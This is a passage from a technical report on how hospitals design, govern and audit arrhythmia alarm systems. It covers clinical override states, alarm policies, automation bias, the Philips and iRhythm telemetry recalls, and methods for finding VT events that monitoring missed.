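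*Ventricular tachycardia and in hospital mortality* (2023) links VT detection to patient outcomes in 5,679 consecutive intensive-care patients. After adjustment for other factors, patients with a VT alert from the existing bedside monitor were no more likely to die than the others. Patients in whom a new algorithm found VT had a higher risk of dying in hospital within 30 days, as did patients whose VT experts had confirmed. This suggests that the new algorithm detects clinically important VT, but the study did not withhold any alarms, and the paper calls for prospective validation.

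A hospital can begin with a silent trial, in which the algorithm reviews live alarms and records its decisions while every alarm still sounds. Experts later label the alarms without seeing those decisions. The trial puts no patient at extra risk and includes the missing signals, network delays and unreadable recordings that a cleaned-up dataset leaves out. A supplier who has run one should be able to say how many patients it included, how many true alarms there were and how many of these the algorithm would have silenced.

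The trial takes longer when dangerous events are rarer. In one month, UCSF's 77 beds produced 168 true VT alarms, excluding the one unusual patient. At that rate, collecting the 299 true alarms needed for a 1% limit would take about two months. But only 12 of the 168 were for VT lasting 30 seconds or more, so a 5% limit for these alarms would take about five months and a 1% limit about two years. Those 12 alarms came from just six patients, and alarms from the same patient may not be independent, so the trial would need more alarms than these estimates assume. Testing a useful limit for sustained VT will usually require several hospitals.

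A design rule can reduce the risk in the meantime. If the monitor still detects ventricular tachycardia (VT) 15 seconds after the algorithm suppressed the alarm, the alarm should sound regardless of the algorithm's decision. Some long bursts of noise would then cause false alarms, but if the algorithm wrongly suppressed an alarm for sustained VT, the alarm would sound 15 seconds late instead of not at all.

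## Designing and governing clinical override

Both nurses and software stop alarms, and nurses often have good reasons to do so. For example, washing a patient can shake the electrodes and set off repeated false alarms for ventricular tachycardia (VT). Some forms of clinical override only silence the alarm, but others can stop the monitor from detecting the arrhythmia at all. A nurse in a hurry may not know which kind she has used.

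### What each override stops

Manufacturers used to label these controls "silence", "mute", "suspend" or "inhibit", with no agreed meanings. According to Har-El's *Subclause 6.8*, which reproduces the drafting committee's rationale for IEC 60601-1-8, "silence" was temporary on some devices and permanent on others. The committee first tried to define many separate states in a large table, but it couldn't agree on the contents and decided that operators would never have remembered the distinctions.

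The standard now names four inactivation states by combining "audio" or "alarm" with "paused" or "off". "Audio" refers to the sound alone, and "alarm" to both the sound and the visual signals. A "paused" state ends by itself, while an "off" state lasts until somebody ends it. An amendment, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2012), added a fifth state, "acknowledged", for alarms that are already active. The table also includes resetting an alarm and changing a limit, which are not inactivation states.

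| Act | What stops | When it ends | What stays visible | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Sound of alarms already active | When the event ends, or after a set time | Message at the bedside | Recommended |
| Pause the audio | Sound, often of later alarms too | After a set time | Message at the bedside | Recommended |
| Switch the audio off | Sound, often of later alarms too | When somebody ends it | Message at the bedside | Recommended |
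| Pause the alarm | Sound and visual signals | After a set time | Symbol for "alarm paused" | Recommended, but the log may miss events during the pause |
| Switch the alarm off | Sound and visual signals | When somebody ends it | Symbol for "alarm off" | Recommended, but the log may miss events while it is off |
| Reset | Signal left over from an event that has ended | At once; the next event alarms normally | Nothing specified | Not specified |
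| Change a limit | Alarms between the old and new limits | When somebody changes it again or loads a preset | The limit, always or on request | Required if the monitor keeps a log for the hospital |

Acknowledging an alarm is usually the safest way to silence it. If a nurse acknowledges an alarm for atrial fibrillation that she already knows about, the VT alarm can still sound, which it couldn't if she paused the audio for the whole monitor. But an acknowledged alarm stays silent for as long as the event lasts. If a patient's oxygen saturation falls from 87% to 70% after the alarm is acknowledged, the monitor may not sound again unless it has a second, lower limit.

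Pausing the audio leaves the message that a person can read from a metre away, but the monitor may turn off the light meant to be visible from four metres, so somebody glancing in from the doorway could see no sign of a problem. Pausing the alarm, rather than only its audio, may also stop the monitor from analysing the signal that triggers it.

Turning down the alarm volume has much the same effect as switching off the audio. If staff can adjust the volume on a monitor with high-priority alarms, the IEC requires the manufacturer either to let the hospital set a minimum volume or to show a warning when the sound may be inaudible.

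Alarm limits can also change unintentionally. IEC (2006) allows a monitor to set them automatically at a percentage above and below the current reading. If a nurse used this function on a patient with a heart rate of 170 beats a minute, a 20% margin would set the limits at 136 and 204, and the heart-rate alarm would stop. The limits should be calculated from a reading that somebody has checked and judged acceptable for the patient.

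The alarm standard's inactivation states don't cover relabelling a beat or rhythm. Relabelling changes the record rather than the sound, and normally lasts until somebody corrects it. If a technician relabels the third beat of a five-beat run from ventricular to normal, the run no longer meets the five-beat definition of VT and may disappear from the report. The software should therefore keep and display the original and new labels, with the name of the person who made the change and the time.

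Rejecting an AI alert is the least clearly defined of these acts. For networks that collect staff responses to alarms, IEC defines "responsibility accepted", "responsibility rejected" and "responsibility undefined", the last meaning that nobody answered in time. A nurse who rejects responsibility isn't declaring the alarm false. She may be busy with another patient, and the system can then send the alarm to somebody else. An AI alert that arrives as a message in the patient's record may not work this way. If it doesn't, the supplier decides whether "dismiss" hides the alert for one person or everyone, and whether the alert can return.

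Logging pauses is only "recommended" in the table, so a monitor can comply with the standard without recording them. After an accident, an investigator may then be unable to tell whether a silent alarm had failed or a nurse had paused it. If the monitor does log pauses and acknowledgements, it must record when they happened. A buyer should require the monitor to log every override, including resets, and who made it.

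### The hospital's written rules

Since January 2026, US hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission have had to follow NPG.01.05.01, which replaced an earlier patient safety goal on alarms. The requirement has two parts and appears in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025).

First, the hospital must identify the most important alarm signals to manage. It must consider the views of medical staff and clinical departments, the risk to patients if an alarm fails or goes unanswered, whether the signal is needed or just adds noise, the hospital's own incidents, and published guidance. An alarm audit provides much of this information.

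Second, the hospital must have a written policy for managing those alarms that covers at least eight topics. The second column shows one possible set of rules for a VT alarm on a telemetry ward.

| Required topic | Possible rule for the VT alarm |
|---|---|
| Appropriate settings | Five ventricular beats at more than 100 a minute, high priority |
| When staff may disable the signal | During care that shakes the electrodes, with a nurse at the bedside |
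| When staff may change parameters | After reviewing the patient's rhythm |
| Who may set parameters | The hospital's alarm committee |
| Who may change them | The charge nurse, on a doctor's order |
| Who may set them to "off" | A doctor, for a patient who would not receive treatment for VT |
| Monitoring and responding | The assigned nurse replies within 30 seconds, or the alarm goes to a second nurse |
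| Checking the alarm | At every shift change: limits, on/off status, delays, and whether staff can hear it in the corridor |

The goal does not specify correct limits, a maximum pause or target response times. It also doesn't mention pausing, so the policy should state that "disable" includes a pause. It doesn't mention software that suppresses alarms either. Activating such software allows it to switch off individual alarms, so the hospital should require approval from the same people who may switch off an alarm by hand.

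Bernstein (2026) explains in *Joint Commission 2026 Physical Environment Standards* that surveyors inspect hospitals against the performance goals for medical equipment, even though these goals are not linked to the federal conditions for taking part in Medicare. He does not discuss the alarm goal, which presumably has the same status. One goal he lists requires a process for investigating equipment failures and user errors. A forgotten pause belongs in that process, where the hospital can look for a design fault as well as a nurse's mistake.

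Many of the settings that enforce a policy are available only to the hospital. Under the alarm standard, staff may be able to shorten or lengthen a pause, but only the hospital can change the maximum. It can also restrict who may silence alarms remotely. If a manufacturer judges the risk acceptable in its risk assessment, it may offer a control that switches off all alarms or all sound indefinitely. According to Har-El's *Global indefinite ALARM SIGNAL inactivation states*, a monitor with this control must give a periodic reminder signal and let the hospital disable the control. Hospitals should normally disable it on wards where patients are at risk of dangerous arrhythmias.

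The standard lists passwords, fingerprints and voice recognition as ways to restrict access. Requiring a login is reasonable for changing a default or switching off an alarm, but a poor choice for silencing a sound during an emergency, when a few seconds' delay would prolong the noise and take a nurse's hands away from the patient.

Staff may not follow written rules, so somebody has to check the monitors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, describe a programme in a recovery room in Henan, China, that included checks of alarm limits, on/off status and delays. These checks were based on a recommendation to check at the start of each shift and whenever the patient's condition changed. Staff knowledge and fatigue scores improved, and there were fewer adverse events.

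The study compared results before and after a programme that made many changes at once, so it can't show how much the checks contributed. The team also left out the recommendation that hospitals create alarm policies and procedures, citing the cost of networked technology and the difficulty of collecting data across the hospital. A single department can organise checks at the start of a shift, but someone with wider authority has to decide who may switch off an alarm, especially when patients and staff move between departments.

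### A pause that outlasts the task

Suppose a nurse on a telemetry ward starts washing a patient at 14:00. Movement sets off false VT alarms, so she pauses the VT alarm for five minutes, the ward's maximum. She finishes at 14:02 and leaves. At 14:03 the patient goes into VT at 180 beats a minute. The pause ends at 14:05, the monitor checks the rhythm again, and the alarm sounds a few seconds later.

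The pause delayed the alarm by two minutes, which could be fatal if the patient had no pulse. If the VT had stopped by itself at 14:04, the alarm might never have sounded, and the log might have contained no sign of the event. The patient's doctors would then have lost an important warning that the VT might return.

Several design choices could have alerted somebody sooner.

| Design | When somebody would learn of the VT | Cost |
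|---|---|---|
| Two-minute maximum pause | Seconds after 14:03 | False alarms return during longer tasks |
| Sound-only pause at the bedside, with alarms still active at the central station | Seconds after 14:03, if somebody is watching | Central staff receive the false alarms from the wash |
| Sound-only pause at the bedside, with escalation between handsets | Seconds after 14:03 for the first nurse; 30 seconds later for the second if the first doesn't answer | False alarms interrupt nurses elsewhere |
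| Asystole and ventricular fibrillation alarms that staff cannot switch off | When the VT turns into one of these rhythms | Some false alarms continue during care |
| Reminder signal every minute | 14:03 or 14:04, but only if somebody hears it and checks the patient | More noise on the ward |

Shortening the maximum pause is the easiest of these changes. The alarm standard sets no maximum, although a standard for a particular kind of device may. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) offers model wording for such limits, with an intensive-care ventilator as one example. To choose a limit, a hospital can time a sample of washes, turns and electrode changes, then pick a length that covers most of them. If the limit is too short, nurses may switch the alarm off instead, so the hospital should restrict "off" when it shortens the pause.

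Escalation and remote display work only if the monitor keeps detecting VT. If the nurse pauses the alarm itself, the monitor may have nothing to send to the central station or a second nurse. A sound-only pause avoids this problem, provided it silences only the bedside speaker. A network failure would remove the protection, so if a monitor's sound is switched off for all alarms, IEC requires the monitor to turn it back on when it loses contact with the distributed alarm system. The clause doesn't mention temporary pauses, so a buyer should ask what happens if the network fails during one.

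The standard requires a way for operators to stop an alarm's sound, so "cannot be switched off" should mean that staff can silence the alarm briefly but not indefinitely. In this case, exempting asystole and ventricular fibrillation alone would help only after the patient had become much worse.

The best choice for this ward is probably a two-minute, sound-only pause, with alarms still active at the central station. A technician who sees VT during the pause can call the nurse, who can confirm in a few seconds that she is washing the patient. Those calls take time, and their number depends on how often routine care causes false alarms. The hospital should count them during a trial and make sure the technician isn't too busy to notice VT in another patient.

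The length of a pause matters more when pauses are routine. If a patient has six five-minute pauses a day, and each lasts three minutes longer than the task, the alarm is off for 18 unattended minutes, or 1.25% of the day. At that rate, about two of UCSF's 168 true VT alarms (again leaving out the one unusual patient) would have occurred during those minutes. The true number could be higher, because turning or washing a very ill patient may itself bring on an arrhythmia.

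### What a human check can catch

Suppliers often point out that a clinician makes the final decision. How well this protects patients in practice depends on what the clinician sees, how independently she judges it and how much time she has. The later section on the safety argument covers the legal duties of human oversight.

A nurse who reviews alarms can dismiss false ones, but she can't recover an alarm that the software suppressed without her knowledge. Suppose 100 patients have ventricular tachycardia and the software wrongly suppresses the alarm in five of them. The nurse sees the other 95 alarms and mistakenly dismisses four, so nine events go untreated. Even if she had dismissed none, five would still have gone untreated, because she couldn't override a suppression she didn't know about. To make these alarms recoverable, the system has to show the nurse that it suppressed something,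 or send the suppressed alarm to another reviewer in time to act.

A list of suppressed alarms at the bedside is only a partial solution. A nurse who has to check every entry immediately is saved little work, and one who waits until the end of the shift will be too late for a cardiac arrest. A delayed check can still find short runs of VT that affect later treatment. For sustained VT, the automatic 15-second backstop described earlier gives better protection than a list.

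The reviewer may also accept a wrong output because the machine produced it, an error called automation bias. An ECG reader who sees "noise" printed above a trace may look less carefully for VT. The reader and the software can also make the same mistake independently, because a distorted trace is hard for both to interpret. The experts who labelled the VTaC alarms often disagreed, even though they worked from stored recordings and did not have to decide in seconds whether to leave another patient.

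A hospital or developer can measure automation bias by testing readers on traces that each come in three versions: unlabelled, correctly labelled and wrongly labelled. Each reader should see only one version of a given trace. The bias is measured by how many more errors readers make on wrongly labelled traces than on unlabelled ones. The results in the table are invented.

| Version of the trace | Readers' error rate |
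|---|---|
| No label | 15% |
| Correct label | 8% |
| Wrong label | 40% |

If the classifier is correct for a share *a* of traces, and the traces it gets wrong are as difficult as the rest, the readers' overall error rate is:

error = 8% × a + 40% × (1 − a)

With a classifier that is 95% accurate, the readers' error rate falls from 15% to 9.6%. The labels reduce errors on average as long as the classifier is more than about 78% accurate. But when the classifier is wrong, readers correct only 60% of its mistakes, whereas unaided readers would have got 85% of those traces right. A safety calculation that multiplies the classifier's error rate by the error rate of unaided readers would therefore underestimate how often the classifier's mistakes go uncorrected, giving 0.75% of traces (5% × 15%) instead of 2% (5% × 40%).

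Asking readers to record their own answer before they see the label should reduce the bias, though it takes longer. This is practical for recordings made at home and for doubtful cases in an audit, but much less so for a nurse responding to an alarm. The nurse can get an independent check by seeing whether the patient is awake, has a pulse and has normal blood pressure. An interface for reviewing alarms should therefore show the pulse waveform beside the ECG, not only the classifier's label.

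### When staff dismiss AI alerts

Some hospitals use AI to predict that a patient will deteriorate over the next few hours. A nurse can verify asystole by looking at the monitor, but she can't verify such a prediction that way, and a patient who looks well may still become ill later. The dismissal rate is easy to count but isn't very informative by itself. The next table describes two invented wards, each with 1,000 alerts, of which 150 came before a deterioration.

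| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts dismissed | 800 | 800 |
| Dismissed alerts followed by deterioration | 30 | 120 |
| Share of correct alerts dismissed | 20% | 80% |

Staff on both wards dismissed 80% of alerts. Staff on ward A chose fairly well which ones to dismiss, while staff on ward B did no better than chance. Because 85% of the alerts were false, staff who judged every alert correctly would have dismissed 85%. A high dismissal rate therefore doesn't prove that staff are careless or distrust the AI, and a falling rate may mean only that they have stopped questioning it.

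When true alerts are very rare, a high rate of correct dismissals can hide a complete failure to respond. On the children's ward in the larger video study, a nurse who dismissed every alarm would have been right 99.6% of the time but missed all 50 actionable alarms.

A supplier or hospital reporting on an AI alert should give:

- the number of alerts accepted, dismissed and left unanswered
- how many patients in each group deteriorated
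- how many staff were already treating when the alert arrived
- the time from the alert to the first examination or treatment.

The third figure distinguishes useful warnings from correct ones that came too late to help. "Accepted" also needs a definition, because in some software it may mean only that somebody opened the message.

A separate Joint Commission goal, NPG.01.05.02, requires written criteria for early warning signs of deterioration and how staff should respond to them. The goal doesn't mention AI, but a hospital that uses an AI score as a warning sign should write down what staff must do after an alert, such as examine the patient within 15 minutes. Without that rule, two nurses could respond to the same alert differently, and both responses would appear in the log as acceptances.

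### Override logs as training data

Most entries in an override log record what a person did, not whether the alarm was true. This limits their value as labels for training the next version of a classifier, even though a hospital collects thousands of entries a month without paying annotators.

| Log entry | What it shows | Why it is a poor label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound silenced | Somebody probably responded | Staff silence true alarms too |
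| Alarm paused | Staff expected needless alarms | It also covers alarms that had not happened yet |
| Limit changed | The old limit may not have suited the patient | The earlier alarms may have been true |
| Beat relabelled | A reader disagreed with the classifier | It is the best label here, but an unchanged beat may be one nobody checked |
| AI alert dismissed | Somebody decided not to act on it | The person may have been busy, or already treating the patient |

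Treating silenced alarms as false when training a network would be the most dangerous mistake. A nurse who finds a patient in cardiac arrest may silence the monitor so that the team can hear each other, and the network would then learn that the patient's trace was a false alarm. The alarm standard already allows a similar problem during live monitoring. According to a note from IEC, an intelligent alarm system can lower an alarm's priority because somebody silenced it. A buyer should ask whether a monitor does this and whether the hospital can prevent it.

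Successful treatment can also corrupt the labels for an AI that predicts deterioration. If a nurse accepts an alert and gives treatment that prevents the patient from getting worse, a simple comparison with the outcome will count the alert as false. Retraining on those labels would teach the system to give fewer of the warnings that helped most. The developer needs to include the treatment in the analysis, or have experts judge whether the patient was in danger when the alert appeared.

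Suppression also leaves a gap in staff feedback, because staff can't correct decisions about alarms they never see. Suppose a unit has 1,000 VT alarms, of which 100 are true, and the software suppresses 600, including 12 true ones. Staff can respond only to the other 400. A developer who retrains the software on those responses will never learn about the 12 mistakes, and the next version may repeat them. If a new version suppresses more alarms, staff will have even fewer to correct.

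To fill the gap, the system has to store the waveforms of suppressed alarms so that experts can label a random sample of them. In this example, a sample of 300 would contain about six of the 12 wrongly suppressed alarms. When training on the combined data, the developer should count each sampled alarm twice, because it represents two suppressed ones.

Staff can make the logs more useful by recording the reason for an override, such as "movement", "true, already known", "treating now" or "cannot attend". Asking for a reason every time adds work during care, and people in a hurry will pick whichever option comes first. Hospitals should instead ask about a small sample of overrides shortly afterwards, while the nurse still remembers the patient. Experts should then label the waveforms without seeing the nurses' answers. The hospital can use the experts' labels to train the classifier and the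 nurses' reasons to help decide which alarms, limits and controls to change.

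## Finding the events that monitoring missed

Unlike a false alarm, a missed event may leave no record that somebody can check. If a patient's heart races for a minute at 3 a.m. and no alarm sounds, the log looks ordinary and the patient may recover without anyone knowing. A hospital that audits only its alarms can therefore calculate its PPV accurately and know nothing about the events it missed. To find them, it has to check the periods when no alarm sounded.

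### Where events get lost

An event can drop out at five places between the patient and the person who should respond.

| What went wrong | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | An electrode comes off before the patient goes into VT | A gap in the trace |
| Not detected | The classifier labels the ventricular beats as normal | The waveform |
| Detected but not routed | Software withholds the alarm, or a server fails to pass it on | The waveform and the detector's log |
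| Routed but not noticed | The message reaches a handset in an empty office | A delivery record with no reply |
| Noticed but not acted on | A nurse mistakes real VT for movement | A record that somebody silenced the alarm |

The last column determines how an investigator can find the event. An expert reading stored waveforms can't find an event that no electrode picked up, and a delivery log won't contain an event that the classifier overlooked. If several things went wrong, the investigator should record all of them, because fixing one may only expose the next.

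Some cases are hard to classify without good logs. A paused alarm, for example, can look like a detection failure. In the deaths that Bråberg and colleagues described, either staff had turned the alarm off or nobody had answered it. Alarm fatigue may contribute to both, but a hospital would prevent the first kind by limiting the "off" control and the second by escalating unanswered alarms to another nurse.

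Reports to regulators show some of these failures. The FDA's *TPLC* database page on arrhythmia monitors lists 13,975 reports from 2021 to spring 2026. The most common device problem is "No Audible Alarm", with 2,304 reports, and another 881 concern communication or transmission. The page doesn't give the number of monitors in use, so these counts can't be converted to rates. A report also requires somebody to notice a fault, so the reports are unlikely to include an arrhythmia that the software missed in a patient who recovered.

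### The Philips telemetry service

A mobile cardiac telemetry service run by Philips and its subsidiary Braemar provides the clearest recent example of events lost after detection. Patients at home wear a sensor that sends ECG events to a program called the Monitoring Service Application. The program passes them to technicians, who review them and report the important ones to the doctor who ordered the monitoring.

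According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, some events received between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician. They included episodes the algorithm had identified as VT, atrial fibrillation, pauses, fast rhythms that start above the lower chambers, and second- or third-degree heart block, in which some or all impulses fail to pass from the upper chambers to the lower ones. Some met the criteria for notifying the doctor, but the doctor was not told.

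FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) traces the fault to a disabled "Secondary Analysis" step. The entry covers software versions 6.5 to 7.4, which suggests the step stayed off through several updates. It also lists 41,282 customers and a single copy of the software, so one wrong setting could affect the whole service.

The FDA lists the cause as "use error", though it can revise this finding until the recall ends. Philips' *Statement On Mobile Cardiac Telemetry (MCT) Service and Event Diagnostic Service Recall* (2025) calls the fault a "software configuration issue". Both could be true if someone chose the wrong setting. Because there was one central copy, that person was more likely to work for the service than to be a doctor or patient. Neither account explains who disabled the step or why it stayed off for two years.

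Philips says its surveillance of products already in use found the fault, and that the service now works normally. But doctors heard about the fault months after the affected period ended. The FDA's entry gives December 18, 2024 as the start of the recall, while MedTech Dive cites November 20 from the same database. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* also puts the first notice in November. On either date, more than two years had passed before the doctor of a patient monitored in July 2022 was told.

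The correction depends on the doctors as well. Each practice logs on to a website, looks through its list of affected patients and chooses whether Philips should reprocess the data for all, some or none of them. Philips then posts a report of any changes. According to the FDA notice, newly found urgent events appear in that report but don't trigger the usual notification. Philips doesn't contact patients, so a patient whose practice never logs on may not learn of an old episode of heart block.

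### What the injury reports establish

The FDA put the recall in its most serious class and knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. It doesn't describe the individual cases, so the public record doesn't establish that lost events caused the injuries or deaths. To show that a lost event caused a death, an investigator would need evidence that the episode was real and not noise, that it met the criteria for notifying the doctor, that the message would have arrived in time, and that treatment would probably have saved the patient. The service isn't intended for people with potentially life-threatening arrhythmias who need inpatient monitoring, and even perfect routing might have been too slow to help in a cardiac arrest.

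The reports may also understate the harm. A patient who had a stroke after an unreported episode of atrial fibrillation would be counted only if somebody connected the two. Outsiders also cannot calculate how often the service failed, because neither the FDA nor Philips gives the number of lost events in these notices. The recall entry's figure of about 130,000, which Fierce Biotech takes to be the number of patches distributed, indicates the size of the service, not the number of patients harmed.

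### The test that would have shown the fault

Testing the detection algorithm alone would have missed this fault, because the algorithm had identified the episodes. An end-to-end test could have revealed it. In such a test, the company registers a fictional patient, plays a recording with known arrhythmias into a real sensor, and checks that a technician sees each event and that a test "doctor" receives each notification.

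The recording has to include every type of event and send some through every processing route, because only some of the events were lost. If the disabled step affected one type of event, the first test event of that type would have exposed the problem. A short test could easily have missed a random loss, since with 5% of events lost, all ten events in a test would still arrive 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For random losses, it's better to compare the number of events the server received with the number the technicians opened, because this checks every real event.

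### Notifications withheld by a limit

The FDA's action against iRhythm also concerned missed notifications. The company's Zio AT patch records the ECG for up to 14 days and sends suspected events through a wireless gateway while the patient wears it. After the patient returns the patch, the company analyses the whole recording and can find events that the doctor should have heard about earlier.

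FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), a warning letter, describes a patch that could transmit at most 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 detected automatically, the latter being about 36 a day over 14 days. Once a patch reached the limit, it stopped transmitting those events. Patients got no sign of this, and doctors got only a small, unexplained alert on a report. Such a limit is most likely to affect patients with frequent arrhythmias or a noisy signal, because they reach it fastest.

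Inspectors had already found 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that warranted a notification but went unreported during wear because of the limit. Their list of observations (FDA, 2022) includes a patient who died after VT and ventricular fibrillation. The doctor had asked to be notified of such events immediately but was notified eight days later. Another customer described 32 minutes of VT with loss of consciousness, which the service reported a week later. Inspectors' observations aren't final findings, but the FDA repeated the concern in its warning letter, which mentions two deaths. iRhythm argued that the limit was a design feature, not a fault. The FDA answered that patches were reaching the limit more often than the company had expected.

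The company also held back data when a patient's registration was incomplete, in some cases because billing or insurance details were missing. The FDA inspectors reviewed 39 such records, some for patients whose doctors had requested immediate notice of critical arrhythmias. A test patient with complete paperwork would not have revealed this problem, so an end-to-end test should also include incomplete registrations.

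After the inspection, iRhythm reviewed 999,328 complaints and sent the FDA 13 further reports of possible harm or malfunction. The agency then named two complaints that the review had wrongly left out. Even a review of this size can miss failures that customers reported.

In October 2024 the FDA cleared a modified Zio AT for patients who don't need critical care, based on laboratory tests rather than a clinical study. The published summary doesn't mention the transmission limit. A buyer should ask whether a limit still applies, who finds out when a patch reaches it, and what happens next.

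### Comparing software with technicians

Finding events that the detector missed is harder because its log doesn't contain them. To find them, Johnson and colleagues had DeepRhythmAI and human technicians analyse the same recordings independently, so that each analysis could reveal some of the events the other missed.

The 14,606 recordings came from a random sample of US patients monitored between 2016 and 2019, for 14 days on average. In their ordinary work, 167 technicians had already labelled them with help from an older algorithm. Cardiologists couldn't read all 211,010 days of recordings, so a program searched randomly chosen ones for events that the technicians, DeepRhythmAI or both had reported. For each type of arrhythmia, it took at most one 34-second strip per patient from each method. It stopped at 500 strips for each critical arrhythmia and 250 for each less serious one, or when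 it ran out of recordings.

Seventeen panels of three physicians labelled the resulting 5,235 strips beat by beat, without knowing why the program had chosen each one. The strips included 2,236 of suspected critical arrhythmias. The researchers then weighted the results to represent all 14,606 patients.

DeepRhythmAI's sensitivity for critical arrhythmias was 98.6%, against 80.3% for the technicians. The table shows the missed findings per 1,000 patients.

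| Arrhythmia | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 s or more | 1.1 | 12.0 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia, 30 s or more | 1.6 | 20.6 |
| No heartbeat for 3.5 s or more | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Third-degree heart block | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| VT, 10 s or more | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| All five | 3.2 | 44.3 |

Almost three-quarters of the technicians' misses were atrial fibrillation or supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers. Both can need treatment but rarely kill within minutes. The rows add up to the totals, apart from rounding, so a patient with two missed arrhythmias appears to count twice.

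In this study, a method missed an arrhythmia if it found none of the episodes in a recording while the other method found at least one. If a patient had seven runs of VT and the software found one, that did not count as a miss. This rule is sensible for diagnosis, because one confirmed run can be enough for a doctor to act on.

The software also raised more false findings than the technicians, 12 per 1,000 patient-days against 5. With 14-day recordings, that is about one false finding for every six recordings, against one for every 14. These rates come from a more lenient analysis, which did not count mistaking one critical arrhythmia for another as an error. In the same analysis, the software had 2.3 misses per 1,000 patients and the technicians had 39.4. In a commentary on the study, Johnson and colleagues explain that they accepted more false findings because a cardiologist can reject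 them, whereas nobody may ever discover a missed arrhythmia.

### Events that both methods missed

These sensitivities exclude arrhythmias that both methods missed. Johnson and colleagues note that including them would lower both figures without changing which method did better. But it would shrink the difference in relative terms. The next table adds hypothetical numbers of shared misses to the published results.

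| Missed by both, per 1,000 patients | DeepRhythmAI's sensitivity | Technicians' sensitivity | Technicians' misses ÷ DeepRhythmAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 80.3% | 14 |
| 5 | 96.5% | 78.6% | 6 |
| 10 | 94.5% | 77.0% | 4 |
| 20 | 90.7% | 73.9% | 3 |

The headline claim that technicians missed 14 times as many arrhythmias as the software therefore holds only if there were almost no arrhythmias that both missed. Shared misses would lower the ratio, but the software would still have missed fewer.

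Two details of the method could have biased the comparison between the software and the technicians. The panels could see on the strips where the software had located each heartbeat, but not how it had labelled the beat. This probably made little difference, because the older algorithm had marked 98% of the same positions in the strips that the technicians got wrong. Unlike the software and the panels, the technicians knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring.

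Medicalgorithmics, which makes DeepRhythmAI, provided the technology, curated the data, ran the statistical analyses and paid the lead researcher consulting fees. Its employees helped to design the study and wrote the program that selected the strips, but none sat on the steering committee. The lead researcher's funding came mainly from Swedish public and charitable funders. The company stores the data, which other researchers can request to check the results, but the software is proprietary. An independent group should repeat the comparison on other recordings before buyers rely on the exact figures.

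The result doesn't transfer to bedside alarms, because a nurse needs to know about each run of VT within seconds, not just that VT occurred, as a doctor reading a two-week report does. The study didn't measure alarm delays or the detection of ventricular fibrillation, and its patients were monitored at home with two ECG leads. It also tested an algorithm, not a complete service. If the Philips fault had occurred in a service using DeepRhythmAI, the software's sensitivity would still have been 98.6%, even though some of its findings would have reached nobody.

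### Reviewing time without alarms

The most direct way for a hospital to look for undetected events is to have experts read randomly chosen stretches of stored ECG in which no alarm sounded, but most stretches contain no such events. Excluding the one unusual patient, UCSF's monitors gave 168 true VT alarms in 48,173 monitored hours. If they had missed one run of VT for every nine they caught, they would have missed about 19, or one every 2,600 hours. An expert who could skim an hour of ECG in five minutes would need more than 200 hours to find each one.

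A hospital can save time by reading more of the stretches where misses are likely. These include periods when the detector's score was just below the alarm threshold, when noise had suspended the analysis, or when the patient had already had VT. The hospital still needs a random sample of everything else. Suppose a month's recordings contain 100,000 alarm-free stretches, of which 1,000 have a score near the threshold. Experts read 300 of those 1,000 and 300 of the rest, and find six runs of VT in the first group and none in the second.

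| Group | Stretches | Read | With VT | Estimated misses | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 1,000 | 300 | 6 | 20 | about 40 |
| All others | 99,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 | about 980 |

The hospital can learn from the 20 or so misses in the near-threshold group. But the large group could still contain hundreds, so reporting only the estimate of 20 would be misleading.

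### Running a second algorithm

A second algorithm can analyze all the stored recordings, so that the experts judge only the events on which it and the monitor disagree. It should differ from the monitor's software as much as possible, for example by using the pulse waveform or other ECG leads, because two versions of the same program are likely to miss the same events.

The overlap between the two lists gives an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose experts confirm 80 of the events that algorithm A found and 70 of those that algorithm B found, with 56 on both lists. B found 56 of A's 80 events, or 70%. If B also finds 70% of all events, its 70 events imply a total of 100. The two algorithms together found 94, so about six are on neither list.

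The calculation assumes that the algorithms miss events independently. In practice, small complexes and noise are difficult for both, so the true number of shared misses is usually higher. The estimate from the DeepRhythmAI results, roughly 0.8 shared misses per 1,000 patients, should therefore be read as a minimum.

### Working back from cardiac arrests

A hospital can find the most serious missed events more easily by starting with the patients who came to harm. It identifies these patients from resuscitation and transfer records, because the alarm log may not contain the events.

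1. List every cardiac arrest, emergency call and unplanned transfer to intensive care among monitored patients.
2. Save the waveforms, alarm settings and message logs for the previous 24 hours before the system overwrites them.
3. Ask an expert who doesn't know when the patient collapsed to mark any dangerous rhythms.
4. Match each marked rhythm to its alarm, its delivery and the response, and note where the event got lost.
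5. Do the same for some patients from the same ward who had no emergency.

Including comparison patients who did not have an arrest helps guard against hindsight bias. If half of them also had short runs of ventricular tachycardia that nobody acted on, a similar run before an arrest may not have been a warning.

UCSF had 17 patients with arrests in a month across 77 beds, so a large hospital would collect about 200 cases a year and a small one far fewer. The method can show what share of arrests followed a missed event, but not what share of all events the monitors missed, because patients unharmed by a missed event never appear on the list.

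### Injecting test events

Test events show whether the alarm path works before a patient needs it. On a ward, a technician can connect a simulator to a spare monitor, start a run of VT and time how long the alarm takes to reach the handset. The hospital should repeat the test at night, in places with a weak wireless signal and after every software or network change. Some test rhythms should be difficult, with small complexes or added noise, because a perfect simulated VT tests little beyond whether the alarm reaches the handset.

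Tests can cause harm if they draw a nurse away from a patient in danger. The charge nurse should know when a test is under way and be able to stop it, and the test's records should be clearly marked "test" so that nobody treats a fictional patient. Even a well-designed test covers only the failures that somebody thought of, which is a reason to count real events as well.

### Reconciling counts at each hand-over

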